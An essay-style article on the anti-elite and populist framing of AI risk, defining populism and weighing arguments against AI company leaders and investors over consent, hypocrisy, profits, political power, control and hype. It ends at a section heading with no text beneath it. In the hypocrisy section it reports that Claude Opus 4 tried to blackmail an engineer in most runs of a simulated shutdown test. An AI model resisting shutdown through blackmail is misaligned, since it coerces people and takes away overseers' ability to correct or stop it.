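# Public and online attitudes toward AI company leaders, and the anti-elite framing of AI risk

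## What the anti-elite framing of AI risk is

The anti-elite framing of AI risk presents the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) as harm that a small, powerful group imposes on everyone else for its own gain. The dangers can be almost anything, from lost jobs and higher electricity bills to human extinction, but the blame always falls on a handful of very rich people who run or finance the companies that build AI. In a typical example, the American commentator Jim Hightower (2026) asked in *Beware* who had elected Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to decide humanity's future.

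Most of the evidence about the framing comes from the United States in 2025 and 2026 and may not hold for other countries. Commentators often call the framing "populist", which is sometimes accurate, but much of the confusion in the debate comes from using the word for any anger at rich people.

### The people accused and the risk at issue

The cast is small. The journalist David Wallace-Wells, in a New York Times essay excerpted in *The populist backlash against A.I. is accelerating* (2026), described AI as the work of just five companies under five particular people. They come first in this list of AI leaders, meaning the chief executives and founders of companies that build advanced AI or supply its chips and computing:

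- Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.
- Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.
- Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX has an AI division.
- Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook.
- Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind.
- Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia.
- Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments.
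- Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI and a large political donor.

Their backers attract the same criticism:

- Venture capital firms, such as Andreessen Horowitz, buy stakes in AI companies.
- Political donors give to super PACs, US committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate their spending with candidates. The largest donors to one of these, Leading the Future, include co-founders of OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and Palantir, according to remarks by Ezra Klein in *People are beginning to sour on AI (and how!)* (2026).
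- Philanthropists pay for research and campaigning on AI safety.

The most extreme danger in the debate is existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, traces the idea to a small group around Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Bostrom argued that an AI might surpass its makers and keep improving itself. If nobody had managed to build human welfare into its goals, it could destroy people in pursuing them, without malice. In his best-known illustration, a superintelligent system told to make as many paper clips as possible turns all available matter, including people, into paper clips. O'Connell never found this convincing, but he notes that the idea has moved far from the fringe. In 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher,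 resigned from Anthropic in protest and put the chance that AI kills everyone by the end of the decade at about 10 per cent, and Amodei publicly agreed.

The AI safety movement is the loose collection of researchers, charities, donors and campaigners who work to reduce severe risks of this kind. Bostrom's story describes a terrible mistake with no villain. People who use the anti-elite framing cast the executives as villains who know the danger and build AI anyway because they expect to profit.

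### What populism means

Mudde (2004), in *The Populist Zeitgeist*, defined populism as an ideology in which society is divided into two uniform and hostile camps, "the pure people" and "the corrupt elite", and politics should express the people's general will. Some scholars reject this definition, but Mudde (2021), in *Populism in Europe*, writes that the broader approach it belongs to, which treats populism as a set of ideas, is about as close to a consensus as the field gets.

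On this definition, the people share the same interests and values, and differences of class or religion among them are secondary. This rules out pluralism, the view that society contains many groups with legitimate, conflicting interests who have to bargain. The definition also treats the people as good and the elite as bad, which rules out elitism. Elitists also divide society into good and evil, but they trust a virtuous few over an amoral many. Because the people are assumed to want the same thing and to be right to want it, nothing may stand above their will, not even a supreme court.

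Populism separates the people from the elite on moral grounds, which casual users of the word tend to miss. For Mudde, having the wrong values puts someone in the elite, while money and power alone do not. This is how a billionaire like Silvio Berlusconi could lead a populist party in Italy. A University of Oslo glossary contrasts populism with socialism, which divides people by economic position. So a complaint that AI executives own too much, however angry, becomes populist only when the speaker also believes that the executives are corrupt and that the people are pure and of one mind.

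Mudde also calls populism "thin" because it includes few ideas about what society should be like. Politicians therefore combine it with a fuller ideology, such as socialism on the left or nativism (hostility to outsiders in the name of the native population) on the right.

Jan-Werner Müller, a political theorist at Princeton, defines populists by their claim that they alone represent the real people, rather than by their criticism of elites. He argues in SSRC's *The Wrong Way to Think about Populism* that criticizing elites doesn't make someone a populist, since any civics textbook tells citizens to keep an eye on the powerful. In *What Is Populism?*, Müller (2017) writes that populists imply they are the 100 percent rather than saying they are the 99 percent. Their claim implies that their rivals are corrupt and that citizens who disagree do not fully belong to the people.

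The two accounts overlap a good deal, since Mudde also thinks that populists deny the legitimacy of opposition, but Müller's test is stricter. Müller (2017) applied it in *The Trump Era* and classed Donald Trump as a populist but not Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator who now campaigns against the AI companies, because Sanders had never claimed to be the only representative of the real America. Mudde's definition is more useful for studying public opinion because it describes beliefs, which anybody can hold and a pollster can ask about. Müller defines populism by a claim that leaders make, and he warns against assuming that their voters share it.

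### "AI populism" and the objections to it

The phrase "AI populism" is older than 2026, but the definition everyone quotes is Jasmine Sun's, according to The Present Age's *A Seat on the Rocket Ship*. In *AI populism's warning shots*, written in April 2026, days after an attack on Altman's home, Sun (2026) described a worldview in which AI is "an elite political project to be resisted" as well as a technology. People who hold it believe that out-of-touch billionaires make AI and push it onto an unwilling public for sinister ends such as layoffs and surveillance. Their objection does not depend on whether the products work. The symptoms Sun listed include local campaigns against data centres, "witchhunts" over AI among creative workers and, at the extreme, assassination attempts.

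Sun's description is looser than Mudde's definition of populism. It includes an elite with bad aims and a public that does not want what the elite is selling, but not a uniform, virtuous people or a general will. An ordinary pluralist who thinks billionaires get too much say could fit it. Some writers do fit Sun's description. CounterPunch's *The New Religion of AI Accelerationism* (2026), for example, called AI development "a deeply coercive and political project" of an oligopoly bound up with the state, but such articles do not show how many other people agree.

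In *AI as the new avatar of American capitalism* (2026), Brian Merchant, a technology writer and the author of a book on the Luddites, agreed that people are angry at billionaires and layoffs but doubted that most are forming a new worldview with AI at its centre. He thought they more likely see AI as an extension of a system that was already unfair, and as something that makes it worse at a time of high housing costs and scarce entry-level jobs. On this view, "AI populism" is ordinary populism applied to AI. Sanders's shift from attacking "oligarchs" to attacking "AI oligarchs", which Hayward noted in *Bernie Sanders, America's unlikely AI oracle* (2026), fits this argument. So does a remark by the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily in The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026) that the last 20 years of technology have made many Americans doubt they will be among AI's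 winners.

Sun concedes a good part of this. She expects most people who protest about AI to do so because of beliefs they already hold, and she suspects that the anti-elite mood of recent years is turning into anger at AI billionaires. She and Merchant still disagree about whether AI has become a target in its own right or is only the latest stand-in for an older one. If Merchant is right, hostility to AI leaders should rise and fall with distrust of business and political elites generally. If Sun has found something separate, some people should hold the worldview she describes without much hostility to other elites. Merchant's evidence doesn't settle the question. He cites a poll in which young people disliked AI and high earners were among the few who liked it, but worry about jobs alone would produce the same pattern.

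The political communication scholar David Karpf raised a different objection in *AI populism is a term that obscures more than it reveals*. He wrote that Sun's definition puts a man who throws a firebomb because he fears extinction in the same movement as neighbours who oppose a data centre at zoning meetings. Karpf argued that the two have in common only that they are a problem for the AI industry, and that a shared label lets the industry use the firebomber's violence to discredit the neighbours. His warning about the label seems right, but it does not show that nobody holds the worldview. Another critic of Sun, in *AI Populism is Coming*, would reserve the term for politicians who use anxiety about AI to win power in the name of ordinary working people. Under that definition, AI populism is a strategy that a party can adopt whatever its voters believe.

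### Three attitudes that can occur apart

Distrust of AI leaders is a judgement about particular people, for instance that Altman does not keep his word. Concern about AI is a judgement about the technology and its effects. The populist belief is about society as a whole, namely that a corrupt elite is acting against the people and using AI as one of its tools.

A person can hold any one of these attitudes without the others. Amodei is plainly concerned about AI but presumably trusts his own leadership of an AI company. A programmer who finds chatbots harmless and useful may still think Zuckerberg is dishonest. Someone may be quite sure that a corrupt elite runs the country but think AI is an overpriced fad.

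Survey questions do not always fall clearly on one side of these lines. The blog post *Artificial Debates* says that people worry about AI, dislike the companies, and think only the wealthy will profit. It calls this combination a textbook setup for a populist backlash, and that political forecast may well be correct. But the belief that only the wealthy will profit is not populist in itself, because an economist could make the same prediction about who gets the money while thinking everyone involved is honest.

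### Criticism of power, and conspiracy theory

Many people criticize the power of AI companies without being populist. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argues in *Artificial Power* that AI is fundamentally about the concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech. One can test such a claim by looking at who owns the chips, the data centres and the routes to customers, without judging the morals of the executives or the virtue of the people.

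The political scientist Joseph Uscinski, quoted in an LSE book review (2019), defines a conspiracy theory as an explanation that traces events mainly to a few powerful people who work in secret to benefit themselves at the expense of the common good. Without the secrecy, this definition would be very close to the anti-elite framing, which may be why people confuse the two. In the University of Oslo glossary's definition, the conspirators also control the course of events and cover their tracks.

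Scholars differ on whether a conspiracy theory has to be unfounded. *Understanding Conspiracy Theories* (Douglas, Uscinski and colleagues, 2019) applies the term to any allegation of a secret plot, true or false. Everyday usage is narrower and more helpful for sorting claims about AI. In that sense, a conspiracy theory is a belief, held without adequate evidence, that a powerful group's secret and harmful plan explains something, so an accurate account of the Watergate conspiracy doesn't qualify. The paper also warns that the label suggests irrationality, and that politicians use it to deflect valid criticism. Critics of AI companies have reason to be wary of the label, because much of what they object to happens in the open. For example, *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* (The New Republic, 2026) reported that Brockman has put millions into a super PAC that opposes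 state regulation of AI.

### Four invented statements

Suppose that a company named Corvane builds advanced AI, and that four people comment on it.

- "Corvane's next model could slip out of human control, and the people in charge are doing their honest best to prevent it." This is concern about AI and nothing more. The speaker's trust in the leaders decides the case.
- "Corvane's owners keep the profits and leave the rest of us with the danger, so Congress should make them pay for any damage." Here is the anti-elite framing of AI risk, in the form of ordinary criticism of concentrated power. It is not populist, because the speaker claims no single will for a virtuous people and proposes a law that others may argue against.
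- "Decent people all want Corvane gone. Its bosses are rotten, anyone who defends them isn't one of us, and no judge has the right to stop us." This is populism. The moral split between a united people and a corrupt elite meets Mudde's definition, and throwing dissenters out of the people meets Müller's.
- "Corvane caused last winter's blackout to get its power station approved, and the engineers who blamed ice took money to lie." This is a conspiracy theory, on the strength of the secret plan and the cover-up, so long as the speaker has no good evidence. If a court later found the payments, the same sentence would describe a real conspiracy.

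Posts and speeches rarely make clear whether the speaker is a pluralist or a populist. Either could say "Billionaires are gambling with our lives," so a researcher who counts such phrases online cannot tell the two apart from the words alone.

### How technology executives became the target

The resentment is older than the present AI companies. *Artificial Debates* recalls the optimism of 1996, when John Perry Barlow declared cyberspace independent of governments, and of Facebook's early years, when Zuckerberg talked of giving people "the power to share". In the late 2010s critics turned on the social media companies over misinformation and privacy, and in 2018 Congress questioned Zuckerberg after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica harvested the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. By 2022, according to the blog, 64 per cent of Americans thought social media had been bad for democracy,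 the highest share in 27 countries. Timothy Noah, in The New Republic's *How the Tech World Turned Evil*, describes counterculture idealists who became greedy monopolists. A photograph in Talking Points Memo's *AI, 'Populism' and the Centibillionaire Shangri-La* shows Zuckerberg, Musk, Bezos of Amazon and Sundar Pichai of Google among the guests in the Capitol Rotunda at Trump's second inauguration on 20 January 2025. According to Financial Express' *Why America's billionaires are finding their support for Trump increasingly costly*, the new administration soon rewrote the rules for technology companies in their favour and took a hands-off approach to AI. All four men had large AI businesses by then, so the old quarrel about social media and the new one about AI involved the same people. OpenAI and Anthropic had played no part in the old quarrel, but many of the people Sun talks to still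 consider them "Big Tech".

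## The arguments made against AI developers and their investors

Critics of the people who build and finance AI rely mainly on six arguments, none of which is populist in itself. Someone can accept one and reject the rest. Two of them are hard to hold together, because people who call AI leaders hypocrites take the danger of AI seriously, while people who accuse them of hype usually think it is exaggerated.

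### Consent

1. The people building advanced AI think it has a substantial chance of killing everyone.
2. Nobody may expose others to so large a danger without their agreement, or the agreement of someone entitled to speak for them.
3. The public has not agreed.
4. So AI leaders wrong the public by carrying on, even if nothing ever goes wrong.

Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, gave the argument its best-known wording when he announced his resignation in September 2026. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, and Bernie Sanders took up the point the next day. Critics on the left and right make this argument in almost the same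 words. Donald Kendal, writing for the conservative outlet The Blaze, compared the situation to Russian roulette in which "the people loading the cylinder are asking to be trusted".

The evidence for this argument comes from the leaders' own estimates. Kendal quotes Musk as saying there may be "only a 20% chance of annihilation", and Amodei as putting the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. Amodei also agreed with Coxon's figure of about 10 per cent by 2030. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who has left Google, has suggested a 10 to 20 per cent chance of a disaster on the scale of extinction in the coming decades. These estimates describe different events, since things could go really badly and leave most people alive, and nobody derived them from data. But the argument doesn't depend on their accuracy. Among eight billion people, a 10 per cent chance of extinction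 is an expected loss of 800 million lives, and someone who believes that number and goes ahead has to answer for it whatever the true risk is.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on how developers build it and how societies govern it. He disagrees with people who imagined AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he had argued that holding back has victims too. His own father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later.

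Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that the public consented. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that Amodei spoke to CNBC on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. He compared AI progress to gaining the ability to drive at 200 miles an hour after years of driving at 60, and said his company was choosing to do perhaps 90. That is still faster than before, and people who never asked for the increase can object to it.

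It is harder to say what consent would look like. Nobody can ask eight billion people, and giving each of them a veto would also stop most power stations. The realistic substitute is a decision by elected governments, and the American government has more or less made one. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "hoax" and rejected the slowdown that Amodei proposed. He arguably accepted the risk on behalf of Americans, but he had no authority to accept it for anybody else, and he can hardly have weighed a danger he does not believe in. The consent argument is a good case for binding law, preferably international, but it does little to show that AI needs everybody's permission.

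### Hypocrisy

1. Anthropic's leaders say that AI which improves itself could escape human control.
2. Nobody who believed this would hurry to build it.
3. Anthropic is hurrying to build it.
4. So its leaders either do not believe their own warnings or are knowingly reckless.

Most critics aim this argument at Anthropic because it advertises its caution, though they could make the same case against several companies. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories wrote that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", and concluded that it "is not a safe AI company". The National counted at least 80 signatories in *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). One of them, the physicist Max Tegmark, said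 that Anthropic's leaders publicly warn of extinction and privately boast to investors that self-improvement is their "competitive advantage".

The organisers accuse Anthropic of promoting self-improvement to investors as a strength, weakening its main safety pledge, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills (Constantin, 2026, *'Not a safe AI company'*).

The charge about self-improvement is well supported. Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that full self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control. Yet the company's share filing describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, and Claude reportedly made more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. The nonprofit evaluator METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast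 as a year earlier.

The record on the pledge is also fairly clear. According to a summary by Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, Anthropic promised in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to stop building if its systems outgrew its ability to control them. That might have meant stopping while its competitors continued. In February 2026 the company dropped the promise to pause alone. Less evidence supports the lobbying charge, which concerns bills in California and New York and which Mint reports as an allegation by the Center for AI Safety.

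The signatories include campaigners for a halt to AI development and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, so this is plainly not one faction's complaint. But the range of names proves less than it seems to, because Verdon may have signed over Anthropic's stance on regulation and the campaigners over the speed of its AI development. Some signatories have also founded AI companies. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) notes that the statement is an accusation about the company's conduct, not a technical test of its models.

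A lawsuit filed six days earlier rests on the same contradiction. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that had already publicised Coxon's warning, joined other nonprofits in suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs want to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. If this tactic works, executives will have a reason to keep such warnings to themselves.

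Conservatives also accuse AI developers of hypocrisy. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, calls it "staggering". He mocks Amodei's "sci-fi warnings" about AI but also criticises Anthropic because Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer in 84 per cent of runs of a simulated shutdown test. These criticisms conflict, because if the test result matters, the warnings are not science fiction.

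Anthropic's defence is that a careful developer at the frontier is better than a careless one. Amodei writes that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. He wants a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety. Anthropic also believes that safety research requires advanced models, a view that Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described in 2023. If Amodei is sincere, the claim that nobody who believes AI is dangerous would build it is false, and the charge of hypocrisy fails.

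Whether Anthropic is right to build is a different question, and it depends on a comparison nobody can observe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe would be 12 per cent if Anthropic did not exist. Anthropic should build if its research and example lower the risk to 10 per cent, but not if its competition makes every other company hurry and raises the risk to 14 per cent, however careful it is in its own laboratories. Amodei can point to some good influence. After his September essay, Altman committed OpenAI to letting in independent evaluators, and Musk and Hassabis expressed support. The abandoned pledge and the doubled speed count against Anthropic.

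In a passage quoted by Fortune (2026), Coxon described Anthropic's staff as "locked in a race to get there first" because they think no rival would be as responsible. He objects to this reasoning because every company could believe the same of itself, which would lead all of them to race.

The defence also depends on Anthropic staying careful now that it has shareholders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the founders effectively choose the other three. But NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the seven founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute, for example over whether to delay a model for more tests.

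### Gains and losses

1. The owners of AI companies collect most of the profit.
2. Workers lose jobs to AI, and households pay higher electricity bills and stand behind the industry if it collapses.
3. It is unfair to make people carry the costs of a venture whose profits go to others.
4. So the owners should pay those costs, or the public should get a share of the profits.

Abigail Spanberger made this a slogan in her successful 2025 campaign for governor of Virginia, promising to make data centres "pay their own way".

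Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its share offering, and the market valued it at $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading. Each of the seven founders holds a stake worth more than $20 billion, so together they own at least $140 billion of the company, or about 8 per cent. NPR puts the combined equity of the 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of nearly $44 million each, although the typical employee surely has much less.

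Critics cite both reported losses and predicted ones. The New Republic's *Americans Hate AI. Will the Democrats Join Them?*, published in November 2025, says that data centres have added billions of dollars to household energy bills in states such as Indiana and Texas, and that IBM replaced hundreds of employees with chatbots. Its larger numbers are predictions, such as Amodei's warning that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. The essay also quotes Altman telling a conference that he thinks "the government ends up as the insurer of last resort" for something as large as AI. A former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund estimated that a crash could destroy $20 trillion of American household wealth.

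Some of these figures also support the case for AI developers and their investors. OpenAI took in $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025 and lost $13.5 billion, and the AI Now Institute writes that AI companies lose money on every user they gain. Those figures imply that investors were paying for the public's use of chatbots. Households could lose $20 trillion in a crash only if they owned the shares, so some of the gains must have reached them.

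Critics can reply that investors expect to get their money back later from customers who by then depend on the product, and that the investments of Anthropic's early backers have now paid off. More importantly, members of the public don't share the costs and gains equally. A family in Indiana with a higher electricity bill may own no shares, and a free chatbot doesn't help them pay it. The argument is strongest about electricity, where a regulator can work out who caused the cost and charge them for it, and weakest about mass unemployment, which in these sources is still mostly a forecast.

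### Political power

1. AI companies and their owners can spend far more than other citizens on influencing politics.
2. Lawmakers respond by writing rules that suit them.
3. In a democracy, citizens should have a roughly equal say over the rules.
4. So AI fortunes are damaging democracy.

Wilcox accuses Anthropic of "rigging the rules of the industry" in its own interest, and notes that it has hired national security and White House officials from the Biden administration. The AI Now Institute, far to his left, makes much the same charge against the whole industry, accusing its "tech oligarchs" of using AI to justify rewriting society's foundations. Besides owners' donations to super PACs, the clearest recent example is a draft federal AI safety law that Anthropic wrote and shared with a few congressional offices. The draft leaked in October 2026. Anthropic's chief federal lobbyist, Anthony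 Cimino, said policymakers had wanted to see what the company's proposals would look like as legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company that circulates a bill is asking for that bill, and he found the terms bad.

The draft is evidence of access but not of control. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all supported some kind of slowdown, but Trump said no. Anthropic is also in a legal battle with the White House, which demanded that the company remove some restrictions on the Defense Department's use of its models. The owners also want different laws. Amodei campaigns for limits on chip exports to China. Wilcox names Nvidia's Jensen Huang as a champion of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Those models compete with Anthropic's closed ones.

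That refutes the claim that AI money always wins, but the argument does not depend on that claim. When two companies' lobbyists cancel each other out, people who could not afford a lobbyist still have had no say. And when a government declines to act, any company that wanted no new law gets its way.

Mark Zuckerberg tried to answer the worry about power in a 6,500-word manifesto published in August 2026 (Common Dreams, 2026). He criticised AI developers who believe the technology will "eliminate most jobs and much of humanity's relevance", and said that Meta would instead build "personal superintelligence for everyone" and put "power in people's hands". His argument has some merit, because wealth has always bought expertise, and a tenant with an expert legal assistant is better placed against a landlord's lawyers.

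Russell Brandom, the AI editor of TechCrunch, replied that the public does not trust technology executives to make new technologies turn out well, and that Zuckerberg's essay shows how they lost that trust. He also worried that chatbots able to conduct lawsuits would flood the courts. His point about trust explains why people won't listen to Zuckerberg, but it doesn't show that Zuckerberg is wrong. A better reply is that "power" has two meanings here. The assistant gives the tenant more power to get things done, but no say over what it will refuse to do, what it costs or what Meta does with the conversation, and Meta could withdraw it tomorrow. Open-weight models would partly address this, since nobody can take back a model people have already downloaded.

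### Control

1. Governments and employers use AI to watch people and to help decide such things as who gets a job or a loan.
2. The people affected usually cannot see how the system reached its decision, contest it or opt out.
3. Whoever runs such a system gains power over them.
4. So AI, as companies now sell it, is a means of managing the population.

The AI Now Institute argues that AI is mostly "used on us, not by us". Its evidence covers more than a decade of automated decisions in banking, hiring and criminal justice, most of it from before chatbots. It considers immigration enforcement the clearest case, because officials there routinely violated legal norms even before they had AI. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that military AI systems "are already used to kill people".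 Kendal, who is on the right, fears that a few corporations, or the government, will decide what people see and think.

The word "mostly" is hard to defend, because the institute collected cases of harm and did not count how often people use AI for their own purposes, which now include a lot of homework and programming. A developer might add that it only makes the tool, and that the police department or the employer decides how to use it. Anthropic has gone further and refused some uses, which led to its fight with the White House.

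Neither answer helps the person the system has judged. A company that sells to an immigration agency knows what the agency does. If the company refuses to sell, a private firm is deciding what an elected government may do with AI, and people who worry about unaccountable power may not consider that much of an improvement. The argument is sound for the particular systems the institute documents, but it does not extend to AI in general.

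### Hype

1. Talk of extinction makes AI look powerful, which attracts customers and investors.
2. It also draws attention away from the harm that AI is already doing.
3. AI companies benefit from both effects.
4. So the public should treat such talk as marketing.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that Anthropic has focused on future catastrophes since its first safety policy and neglected harm from the AI it already sells. Khlaaf also argues that the company used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. Shoker complained in September 2026 that "once again we're talking about existential risk" while more immediate dangers lose priority.

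The complaint goes back at least to May 2023, when Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in 'risk of extinction'* (2023) cited an analysis in which the Tow Center, a journalism research centre, found that the media gave existential risk disproportionate attention compared with problems such as inequality.

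The timing of the companies' warnings in 2026 also looks suspicious. Experts and analysts told the Associated Press that the warnings could help the companies win public favour and shape the rules just as they needed money from the stock market. Having a motive to issue the warnings does not make them false. The warnings also have a downside for the companies, because Public Citizen and its allies are now using them in court. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company has called for regulation for several years, since before it began preparing to sell shares.

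*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed analysis in this debate of the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harm. It reconstructs the claim from newspaper articles and blog posts as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, helps executives dominate policy debates while advocating self-regulation, leads companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that these effects, if real, distract from present harm. For each effect, the paper considers whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anybody.

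- Investment certainly rose. Funding for generative AI nearly octupled from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. But the authors found no evidence that talk of extinction caused this, and they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the money and the fear. Extra money could also pay for work on present harm.
- Executives are prominent in policy debates, but so are academics and campaigners, many of whom signed the 2023 statement. The authors attribute the executives' prominence to their wealth, and observe that tobacco and energy executives traditionally played risks down. They accept that lobbying for self-regulation can distract, but companies in every industry do it.
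- There was little sign that companies steer discussion towards the future. In 2024 Google's Sundar Pichai publicly called biased images from the Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting regulators to risks, which is an odd way to promote them. Scaring people would also be a dangerous strategy for a company that wants less regulation.
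- Politicians had not abandoned the present. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and President Biden's executive order covered bias and fraud.

On balance, Swoboda and colleagues judge the distraction argument "largely unsupported". They argue that attention is not fixed and that worry about one risk can increase concern about others. They allow for some trade-offs. For example, cleaning bias out of training data may do nothing about extinction.

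The paper argues convincingly that critics have not proved their case. It doesn't prove them wrong, because Newsom's record on bills doesn't show how many he would have signed if nobody had mentioned extinction. One author works at the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark chairs and which campaigns on existential risk. The evidence is from 2024 and earlier, and the finding that companies rarely steer discussion towards the future looks out of date. In September 2026 AI executives were describing alarming scenarios in essays and at the United Nations. But they were also asking for regulation, which does not fit the theory that fear is a way to avoid it.

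### What executives and investors write

If the industry were using fear to sell AI, fear should be prominent in what AI leaders publish. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) looked for excessive faith in technology as the answer to social problems, rather than fear, but its results are still relevant.

Pérez-Urbina started with a list of 19people: the chief executives and technology chiefs of Nvidia and of the five companies with the largest share of the generative AI market, the managing partners of large venture capital firms that had invested in OpenAI or Anthropic, and Zuckerberg and Musk, who were added for their influence. In March 2025, Pérez-Urbina searched for blog posts, opinion articles and book chapters by these people that were at least 750 words long and published since 2017, and found 32. Pérez-Urbina kept those who had written the most and most often,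 and took two texts from each. This left 14 texts by seven people: Altman, Amodei, Pichai, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, and the investors Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja. Musk and Hassabis had published nothing that met the criteria.

Pérez-Urbina then labelled individual sentences as for or against the doctrine, counted the labels per thousand words and gave the more important kinds double weight. Two scores follow:

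adherence = pro − anti

balance = (the smaller of pro and anti) ÷ (pro + anti)

In the paper's worked example, a text with 10 points for the doctrine and 5 against has an adherence of 5 and a balance of one third, so it favours technology but includes some of the opposing view.

On average, the texts leaned moderately towards the doctrine, but they varied very widely. Andreessen's two essays were extreme and one-sided, while Amodei's remarks to the 2023 AI Safety Summit were strongly opposed to the doctrine. Ten of the 14 texts described a near-utopian future and claimed that technology drives progress. Thirteen acknowledged risks and then justified them, played them down or offered a solution, often a technical one. Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text than in their earlier one.

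In this corpus, the usual sales pitch was that AI would bring paradise, with dangers to deal with on the way. That counts against the hype argument, at least up to early 2025, and also against the populist picture of an elite that thinks alike.

The study supports only limited conclusions, because seven authors are too few to represent 19 people, let alone an industry. It measures change over time from only two texts per person, so an apparent change may only reflect a difference in audience. Altman's score, for example, jumped between an article for the Washington Post and a post on his own site two months later. Pérez-Urbina warns about this and says the scores are a guide to closer reading and do not measure anyone's beliefs.

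The scoring is also biased toward finding the doctrine. A sentence that admits a risk earns one point against the doctrine, and a sentence that proposes a technical remedy earns two points for it. An engineer who wrote "this model may deceive us, so we need better tools to inspect it" would therefore count as a believer in techno-supremacy, though most people would call that ordinary safety research. Eighteen of the 19 did not sign a 2023 letter calling for a pause, which Pérez-Urbina reads as a sign that they had broken with the concern for safety. But at least four of those 18 (Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Kevin Scott of Microsoft) signed the statement on extinction two months later.

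### Where an argument becomes a conspiracy theory

All six arguments can rest on public evidence, such as share filings, draft bills and executives' own estimates. A conspiracy theory adds an unproven secret plan. The New Republic comes close to a conspiracy theory when it says that AI billionaires "seem to be purposefully inflating this bubble" and are wilfully creating a crisis from which taxpayers will have to rescue them. It accurately reports that chip and cloud companies invest in OpenAI, which then spends the money on their products, and Altman did make his remark about the insurer of last resort. But neither fact shows that anyone wants a crash, in which the billionaires would lose more than anybody.

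Coxon has faced similar suspicion. He accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, yet some people think his resignation was a publicity stunt, which he denies. Wilcox notes that a communications firm was seeking interviews for him, which is evidence that he had help with publicity but not that Anthropic staged his resignation.

The claim that AI leaders are planning to reduce the world's population goes well beyond reasonable criticism. It draws on the consent argument, that executives knowingly accept a risk of mass death, and the control argument, that AI is a means of managing people, but it treats mass death as the goal. The evidence for those two arguments doesn't show any such intent. Amodei's 25 per cent is a published estimate of the chance of failure. The executives and their families would be among the dead, and their companies would have no customers. Believers can treat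 executives' warnings as confessions and their denials as cover-ups, so nothing an executive says could count against the theory. Amodei could answer the consent argument, by contrast, by submitting to a law that lets someone else decide when to stop.

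## The same charge made against the funders of AI safety

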